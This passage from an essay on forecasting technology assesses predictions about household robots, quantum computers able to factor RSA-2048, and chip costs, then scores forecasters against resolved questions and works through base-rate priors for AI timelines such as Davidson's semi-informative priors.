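Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since he has founded several robot companies and his present one sells wheeled warehouse robots. But he has also sold thousands of humanoid upper bodies to factories, and some people with the opposite interest agree with him. He quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which leaders of humanoid companies said the machines were not yet useful products. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus forecast that home humanoids would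 be "all demo and very little product" that year.

One chief executive expects 10% of US households to have a humanoid robot by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. At that rate, it would take about 24 years to install 13 million.

Forecasters of machinery have also been too cautious. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, reviewed US forecasts since 1950 and found that factories adopted the internet much faster than forecasters expected, while the integrated production systems of the 1980s fell short. The internet spread over telephone lines and computers that firms already had, whereas someone must build and maintain each household robot.

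The earlier claim was that half of US homes will have a household robot by the end of 2039. Even Brooks's earliest date for an affordable robot that can merely get around a home leaves five years to reach some 65 million homes, so the 10% base rate from Funk's study of market sizes looks high for this claim.

### A quantum computer that breaks RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is an encryption method that protects much of the traffic on the internet. Its security depends on a number 2,048 bits long (up to 617 decimal digits), which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can find the primes can read the messages. Ordinary computers would take far too long, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find them efficiently. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A prediction that one will factor such a number is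 unusually easy to judge, because the machine either finds the primes or doesn't.

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that advises financial firms, has surveyed experts every year since 2019 on the chance of a quantum computer that can factor an RSA-2048 number within 24 hours. Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, put the average chance at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. Of the 26 experts they surveyed, twelve work in Europe, nine in North America, three in Asia and two in Oceania, according to Marin Ivezic (2026), a quantum-security consultant whose review has the same title as the report. None works in China. Mosca and Piani's firm sells protection against quantum attacks, so an early date would be good for its business, but the survey's question has not changed since it began.

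The experts choose among seven probability bands, such as "unlikely" (5–30%), "about 50%" (30–70%) and "likely" (70–95%). The low end of each of the survey's ranges is the average of the bottoms of the chosen bands, and the high end is the average of the tops, so the range is not a margin of error. In the 2024 edition, the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024), 15 of the 32 experts chose a band below 5% when asked about the next ten years, seven chose "unlikely", five "about 50%", three "likely" and two "very likely" (95–99%). The bottoms of those bands average about 19% and the tops about 34%.

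The disagreement is much wider than that range. In the 2025 survey, six of the 26 respondents put the chance within ten years above 70%, and seven put it below 5%.

### How the answers have moved

The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* (2023) gives a high average for the ten-year horizon of 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023. That average rose to 34% in 2024 and then to 49% in the last year, when the low average rose from 19% to 28%.

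Part of that rise comes from a later deadline, because "within ten years" meant by 2034 in the 2024 survey and by 2035 in the next one. In 2024 the low average climbed from 19% at ten years to 39% at fifteen, about four points for each extra year. Experts with the same beliefs a year later would therefore have given about 23%. The other five points of the increase to 28% reflect new opinions or new respondents.

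The 15-point jump could well reflect new respondents, because the panel shrank from 37 in 2023 to 32 and then 26. When one of 26 experts moves from "unlikely" to "about 50%", the high average rises by about a point and a half, so it would take about ten such moves to produce the jump, and a change in who answered could do it more easily. Ivezic's claim that two or three experts changing bands could cause a headline-grabbing shift therefore seems overstated. The Global Risk Institute tracked 14 people who had answered every survey from 2019 to 2024, and found that their estimates for any given calendar year stayed roughly the same. They were therefore not simply saying "fifteen years" each time, as many forecasters of human-level AI seem to have done.

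Nobody can yet check how accurate these experts' predictions are, because no quantum computer of the right kind exists. Existing machines have factored only tiny numbers. An IBM group factored 15, a 4-bit number, in 2001, and by Brooks's account the record in late 2024 was a 35-bit number. That is about one extra bit every nine months. At that pace, reaching 2,048 bits would take about 1,500 years.

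The experts have a reason not to extrapolate that line. Qubits make errors, and until recently adding more of them mostly added more errors. Engineers can combine many physical qubits into one "logical" qubit whose errors can be corrected, but only if the physical qubits are good enough. Google's Willow processor met that condition, and its logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as its best physical one. If this continues to work at scale, larger machines could run much longer calculations, and the size of the numbers they factor could rise suddenly. Brooks doubts that new error-correction methods will reach production within ten years.

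### Fewer qubits on paper

Meanwhile, the estimated size of the quantum computer needed has fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowered the estimate to under one million. He started from a newer method that needs about a sixth as many logical qubits but some 670 times as many of the most resource-intensive operations, then found ways to reduce the number of those operations.

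Later teams reached lower estimates by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture*, by Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), uses a more compact error-correcting code. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* describes a design with movable atoms that is smaller but slower. The French company Alice & Bob uses "cat qubits", which suppress one of the two main kinds of error by themselves (ScienceAlert, *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer*).

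| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to factor RSA-2048 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | A month |
| Webster and colleagues, faster version | 400,000 | A day |
| Live Science, on movable atoms, March 2026 | 26,000 | Seven months |
| ScienceAlert, on Alice & Bob, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

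Most of these machines would not count in the expert survey, which has a 24-hour limit. The original 20 million should therefore be compared with the 400,000 of the faster Pinnacle design, which is still a fiftyfold reduction in seven years.

Reducing the number of qubits also makes other parts of the machine harder to build. In the Pinnacle design, each qubit must be linked to ten others, and some of those links cross. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a paper from March 2026, argues that for a related code-breaking task, a machine with half a million qubits and four simple links per qubit is probably easier to build than a smaller Pinnacle-type machine. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, calculate that engineers could split a machine of that size into linked modules and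 lose only 16% in speed, provided the links are fast enough.

Alice & Bob's figure assumes that a cat qubit goes 100 years without a bit-flip, the error that turns a 0 into a 1. The company has reached 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. With an hour between flips, the design would still need only about 45,000 qubits, but the largest array of qubits holds 6,100 atoms and can't yet run calculations of this kind.

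Quantum computer makers' plans fall between these numbers. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that IBM aims for 100,000 qubits by 2033. If IBM succeeds, a code-breaking machine in the 2030s becomes plausible, though a company's target deserves the same caution as Ford's missed target for 2021.

### A deadline is not a forecast

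The dates 2030 and 2035 often appear in articles about this threat as deadlines for replacing RSA, and readers can easily mistake them for predictions. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Entrust's 2026 Report*, US standards officials want organisations to start phasing out RSA by 2030 and stop using it by 2035, and other governments are adopting this timetable. The European Union wants operators of critical infrastructure to finish replacing RSA by the end of 2030, and Canada wants it replaced in its government's high-priority systems by the end of 2031.

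Officials chose these dates to leave a margin of safety. An attacker can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption, so a secret that must last ten years needs new protection ten years before that machine arrives. Someone who expected the machine in 2045 would still want such secrets off RSA by 2035. By Mosca's inequality, an organisation is already late if the years its data must stay secret, plus the years needed to replace the encryption, exceed the years until the machine arrives.

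A deadline can reflect risk as well as expected timing. A bank might replace RSA by 2035 because it sees a 5% chance of disaster, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The deadline shows that officials consider the risk too large to ignore, but not how likely they think the disaster is.

The deadlines may also make the event matter less. If organisations replace RSA in time, a quantum computer could fulfil the forecast in 2038 without most people noticing. The claim is a good test of computer forecasting, but the event would be a turning point only for those who had not prepared for it.

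### Moore's law and the price of a chip

Forecasts about ordinary chips have a longer record. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Engineers have since repeatedly predicted when the trend would end. In 2013 Robert Colwell, a former Intel chip designer then at the US defence research agency DARPA, predicted that it would end in 2020 or 2022. Manufacturers have continued to fit more transistors on a chip since then, but more slowly and at much greater cost, so a grader could mark him wrong on density and partly right on economics.

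The earlier claim about the price of computing power is that $1,000 in 2005 dollars will buy 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second by the end of 2033. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999 (about $1,200 in 2005 dollars), performs at most about 4 × 10¹⁴ of these operations per second. The target is roughly 240 times higher. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would multiply performance by only about 23 in nine years, so reaching the target would require progress almost twice as fast. This direct check should outweigh the base rates of 48% to 80% for computing forecasts, which looked encouraging when there was no other evidence.

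### All three together

The household robot claim has the weakest support of the three. The machine doesn't exist, the nearest precedent took decades, and even enthusiasts disagree about whether current designs will work. The quantum computer claim has the strongest support from specialists, although nobody has tested their judgement on this question. The AI claim falls somewhere between the two.

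A prediction that AI, computers and robots will all change in the 2030s can't be more likely than the least likely of those three changes. Every future in which all three happen is also one in which robots change, for example, so the combined prediction can't be more likely than the one about robots.

Suppose, for illustration, that by the end of 2039 there is a 60% chance of a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 in a day, a 25% chance that AI does most paid tasks and a 10% chance that half of US homes have robots. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them would be 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.10, or 1.5%.

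The three predictions are probably related, since better AI would help engineers design robots and perhaps quantum computers. If the robots' chance rises to 30% when the AI claim comes true, and the quantum computer's chance rises to 80% when both of the others do, the joint chance is 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 6%. That is four times the chance if the predictions were unrelated. It could reach 10% only if the robots never arrived without the other two.

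The chance that *at least one* of the three will happen is much higher. If the events are unrelated, it is 1 − 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.90, or 73%. A forecaster who predicts in 2026 that all three will happen, then points in 2039 to the one that did, has replaced a claim that had a chance of a few per cent with one that was likely from the start.

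## Checking forecasters against questions already settled

Many of the people who make forecasts for 2035 have also answered questions about 2024 and 2025, and those answers can already be scored. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, while some company heads and researchers expected it to take over people's work much sooner than it has.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Institute reviews them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

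Four of the results concern AI. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a set of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for secondary-school pupils. The table shows the probability each group had given to the result that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
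| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even good forecasters wouldn't have given all of these results a high probability. If the figures are chances of AI doing at least this well, a group with no bias would average about 50% over many questions, since results would beat its expectations about half the time. By that standard the experts were too cautious, and the superforecasters much more so. The superforecasters' central date for an Olympiad gold medal was 2035, ten years later than it happened.

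The four results are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. Anyone who failed to foresee those advances was likely to be wrong on every question.

The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

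Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

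### How to score a probability

A forecast of 8.6% isn't simply right or wrong, so scorers need a rule that takes account of how confident the forecaster was. The most common is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

For the Olympiad result, the experts' score is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. If AI had fallen short, the scores would have been 0.007 and 0.001. Giving a lower probability than the experts could have improved the superforecasters' score by less than 0.01, but it worsened their score by 0.12. Their forecast was still sensible if they believed 2.3%, because the Brier score is a "proper" rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating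 what they believe.

One question can't show who is the better forecaster, so scorers average over many. The average also depends on how hard the questions were, so a score on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on a set of questions that the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare people with language models. A critic of Metaculus called its forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI "near chance". Metaculus replied that reaching this conclusion required either using a small subset of its questions or believing that a score of 0.207 is as bad as a coin flip.

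### More tests passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel made a similar mistake three years after the tournament. Late in 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The Institute says the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later problems.

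A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. A score of 33% therefore means five solved, and the experts' forecast of 14% means about two. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three. The reader concluded that GPT-5.2 had extended what AI could do by less than its score suggests. The experts' forecast was still wrong, because they had been asked about the best single system.

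The AI Impacts surveys contain earlier examples. In 2016, researchers gave an even chance that AI could write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine, by about 2024, and a history essay that would earn high marks at secondary school by about 2026. Language models were writing such programs by 2021 and such essays by 2023. The researchers gave the same odds that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, by about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems. The best student had scored 90.

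These three examples are not a random sample of the survey's tasks, and the date for folding laundry on the same list passed without a robot that could do it. Like the Olympiad and the programming problems, the three tasks consist of text and have answers that somebody can check.

### Claims that came too early

Company heads have often erred the other way, predicting advances too early. In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, people at most companies were still writing much more than 10% of their code. Amodei replied that the prediction had already come true at Anthropic and some of its customers.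 He hadn't specified whose code he meant, so a grader could count the prediction as right for Anthropic but wrong for the industry.

These claims came from people who benefit when investors and customers are confident. Critics selected them, as they did the carmakers' promises about self-driving, so neither set provides a base rate.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, made the best-known claim of this kind at a conference in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2021 some programs matched radiologists at spotting particular conditions on particular kinds of scan. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, compare them with a patient's history and talk to other doctors. US hospitals kept hiring them, and in 2025 offered a record number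 of training places. That year Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton's claim combined a forecast about a test with one about an occupation. The forecast about the test came much closer to being true, but anyone who followed his advice in 2016 would have acted on the one about the occupation.

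### Grading "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it gives figures for each stage. In the scenario, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the 2025 figures with what happened and puts real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

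Some of the scenario's figures were close. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

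The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. A simple mean of the 15 predictions gives 75% and the median gives 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The AI Futures Project preferred to average over categories so that computing power would not dominate. One prediction also has two possible scores, because the original graph of how long a programming task AI could complete contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed and 104% as fast as the underlying model predicted. In July 2026 the project raised its overall estimate to about 75%, which matches the simple mean from the first grading only by coincidence.

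The scenario's year of rapid change begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project's own estimate from the first grading was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

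This calculation assumes that if revenue and test scores are advancing at 65% of the predicted pace, the automation of research is too, and nobody has checked that. The project also graded its own predictions. A scenario has no Brier score, because it isn't a probability. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, gave the early 2030s as his median date for fully automated programming, so events could fall well behind the scenario and still match his forecast.

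*Situational awareness: a two year scorecard* grades the essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. It marks as wrong his claim that secret algorithms would give US companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. His forecast that AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 is still open, and the scorecard lists superintelligence in the 2030s as "pending". The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts and counts 33 (48%) as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses.

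### One year of forecasts

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is the broadest check on forecasts for 2025. It compares the results with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
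| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did much better on tests than the tournament's participants. They were predicting one year ahead instead of three, and they could see that language models were improving quickly. On three yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were, the median answers were 60%, 65% and 30%, and OpenAI raised all three. Those medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

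People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later, and the second group's slight lead could easily be chance. A forecaster's accuracy on 2025 therefore doesn't help much in choosing between a date of 2029 and a date of 2045.

### From tests to the economy

One reason may be that the two groups expect similar benchmark results but disagree about what those results mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Lifland expects it much sooner. Erdil's view doesn't depend on slow progress on benchmarks, because he thinks they are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing people's jobs. A surprisingly high score on FrontierMath should change the mind of someone who doubted the models' mathematical ability, but it is little evidence against Erdil's argument.

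RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A system could therefore beat the human baseline and still be unable to run a research project. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late.

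By contrast, forecasters underestimated revenue. The three companies' annualised revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, from about $6.4 billion, and even a group that mostly expected rapid progress guessed only half the final figure. Businesses evidently found uses for AI faster than forecasters expected. But a company can spend heavily on AI tools while its staff still do most of the work, so revenue is only indirect evidence for the claim that AI will take over most paid tasks by the end of 2039.

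Correcting a forecast for its author's past errors is therefore difficult. A superforecaster whose date for the Olympiad was ten years too late should probably move other dates for mathematics earlier. Moving the date for automating most jobs ten years earlier as well would assume that both forecasts are wrong for the same reason, and Hinton's date was too early, not too late.

In a more direct test, the Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. This was disappointing, because argument hadn't settled the disagreement about risk either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion,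 with incentives to share the best arguments, left both sides about where they had started. But the test used only 38 questions, and many had nothing to do with AI. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Accuracy over ten and twenty-five years

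Few studies have followed stated probabilities for as long as a forecast for the 2030s requires. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much from old forecasting exercises. Forecasters had rarely given probabilities, which are needed to judge their results, since being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50% confidence but bad for someone who claimed 90%. Many forecasts were also too vague to be judged right or wrong, such as one from 1964 that expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000.

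Muehlhauser did find a hint in a tournament whose questions mostly ran for one to six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the more likely answer. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate a year before the close as four months before it. He thought this was compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods, but one year is a short period from which to extrapolate to fifteen. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions* (Prieto, 2022) similarly found that Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its grants were no less accurate over longer horizons. A typical question in that set is whether a grantee will reach a milestone.

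The longest record comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether certain borders would change. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. The table shows the average Brier scores alongside the score for predicting no change.

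| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: no change | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: no change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but even at 25 years the nuclear specialists had given an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other people. Knowledge of a subject can help at long range, but one can't assume it does without checking, and nobody has yet been able to check this for AI over 25 years.

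Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small, that forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and that the nuclear results depend on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. They also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. A turning point in AI would be a fast change with no earlier cases to learn from.

The study does suggest a useful check on anyone's dates. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening within T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years raised that figure too little for longer spans. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance in the next five years should give it about 49% within fifteen, unless they have a reason to think the chance will fall. A forecaster who gives 20% for five years and 30% for fifteen may not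 have adjusted enough.

Tetlock and colleagues also looked at how a rare event affects a good forecasting record. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the others gave 13%. There was no war, so the specialists got the better, lower score, 0.01 against 0.06. If there had been one, they would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. Forecasts of an AI turning point have the same problem. Each year without one improves the relative score of the people who gave it the lowest probability, whether they understood the technology or just doubted that much would change.

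## Combining base rates with expert opinion

Combining base rates and expert surveys into one probability takes four steps: choosing a starting probability that ignores the experts' dates, working out how far their predictions should move it, pooling it with other estimates, and adjusting for evidence that those estimates left out. It is best to choose the starting probability before reading the surveys, because anyone who has just read that experts expect 2047 will find that date hard to ignore.

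One example is the claim that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as the AI Impacts surveys define it, will first become feasible between the start of 2030 and the end of 2039.

### A starting probability without the experts

In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After s successes in n trials, the estimated chance of success in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The imaginary success matters for AI because it keeps the estimated chance above zero for something that hasn't happened yet.

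In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. He counted each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as one failed trial. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. This chance falls slightly with each further failure, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 comes to 20%.

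The same rule gives an 11% chance that HLMI first arrives in the 2030s. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 years without success, and the chance of going k more years without success is 71/(71 + k). That is 96% for the three years to the end of 2029 and 85% for the thirteen years to the end of 2039, and the 11% is the difference between them.

Davidson thinks the rule is far too optimistic. Before any trials it gives a 50% chance of success, so someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which should not matter. The ten-year probability is 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials.

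### Davidson's replacement for the 50%

Davidson kept Laplace's method but chose a lower chance for the first year, based on how hard such projects usually are. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior". A prior is a probability held before looking at some body of evidence. If the first-year chance is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). For example, a first-year chance of 1/300 falls to 1/364 after 64 failed years.

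He used four reference classes to choose N. The one he found most relevant consists of ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build. He listed 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years, and derived a cautious figure of 1/300 a year and an optimistic one of 1/50. The cautious figure allows for the failures that a list of successes leaves out. The second class, technologies that transformed work and society, suggests less than 1/130 because such technologies are so rare. The third, transformative technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020, suggests less than 1/100, because a higher figure would imply that several of them should arrive every few decades. The last class, famous mathematical conjectures, has the best data and gives about 1/170, but solving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

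Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. The second column of the table gives his results, and the third applies his formula to the claim about the 2030s.

| First-year chance | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | HLMI in the 2030s, seen from the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 11% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 5% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 3% |
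| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1% |

The third column is probably a little high, since HLMI covers every task and Davidson's AGI covers only cognitive ones.

The start year can matter as much as the reference class. Someone could argue that serious attempts began only in about 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Laplace's rule then counts fewer failures and gives 43% by 2036, compared with 20% for a 1956 start. Starting with the industrial revolution in 1800 gives 7%. For HLMI in the 2030s, the figures are 22.5% from 2000, 11% from 1956 and 4% from 1800. The start year matters much less with a first-year chance of 1/300, because a few decades of failure are weak evidence to someone who already expected a wait of centuries. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 then raises Davidson's figure for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

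Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system, instead of as a year. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials, and his central estimate rose from 4% to 8% using researchers' work and 15% using computing power. He gave the three versions equal weight, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusted the weights because AGI had not yet been developed. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

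Davidson's 8% is now out of date. He calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, partly because fewer years would be left. Spreading the 4.6% evenly over 2026 to 2036 gives about a 4% chance of AGI arriving in any ten of those years.

The worked estimate starts from 10%, close to Laplace's 11% and generous by Davidson's standards. The effect of using 4% instead comes later.

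### What is wrong with such a prior

The most basic objection to the model is that research has no "first trial". Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* explains the model as a series of yearly attempts with a constant but unknown chance of success. One reader accepted this as a rough model but called a clear-cut first trial "utterly wrong" and the resulting prior "useless". Research does accumulate, so the work of 1957 did not simply repeat earlier attempts with the same chance of success. Davidson replies that his choice of inputs affects the answer more than the assumption about trials does. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of two.

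That comparison holds only if nobody knows how many steps remain. The model excludes what AI systems can do by design, so its estimate is the same whether the best program of 2026 can barely play draughts or can win mathematics contests. This is useful in a starting estimate, because forecasters can then add evidence about ability once, at a later stage, but it would be a serious fault in a final estimate.

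A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues for nearer dates, but the argument is too weak to change the 10%. The argument is that if the number of people interested in the timing of AI grows exponentially until AI arrives, most of them will live near the end of the wait, so a person who is interested today should expect to be near the end too. Someone could have reasoned the same way at any time when the field was growing, including the 1960s, and would have been wrong.

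### What one prediction is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 50% of forecasters would name the 2030s if HLMI were going to arrive then, and 40% would name that decade if it were not. The likelihood ratio for one prediction of the 2030s is then 50/40, or 1.25.

Using the ratio means converting the probability to odds, multiplying the odds by the ratio, and converting the result back to a probability. A belief of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the ratio of 1.25 gives odds of 0.3125, which is a probability of 0.3125/1.3125, or about 24%. Hearing the prediction should therefore raise a 20% belief by only about four percentage points.

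Nobody has measured the 50% and the 40%, but the forecaster's habits give some idea of the ratio between them. Someone who always expects AI in about twenty years would have named the 2030s in 2014 whether or not the claim was true, so both percentages would be near 100 and the ratio near 1. A forecaster who has named distant dates for decades provides stronger evidence by switching to the 2030s. If such a sceptic would name the 2030s 30% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 3, and a prior probability of 20% rises to 43%.

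Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. A newspaper looking for bold forecasts will find someone who predicts a turning point in the 2030s whether or not one is coming, so a published forecast has a likelihood ratio close to 1 even when the forecaster is well informed.

The 35% success rate from the Bryce study can't replace either percentage in the ratio, because it is the share of forecasts that came true, not the share of forecasters who would make the forecast in each case.

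### Ten forecasters with the same sources

If ten forecasters independently predicted a turning point in the 2030s, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, the combined ratio would be 1.25 to the power 10, or 9.3. That would raise a 20% probability to 70%. But forecasters read the same surveys and essays and look at the same test results, so their errors are likely to be similar.

A simple correction comes from the statistics of averages. Suppose n estimates are equally uncertain and each pair has a correlation of r, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Their average is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

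effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten forecasters and r = 0.6, the effective number is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Using it as the power in place of 10 is a rule of thumb, but it shows how large the effect can be.

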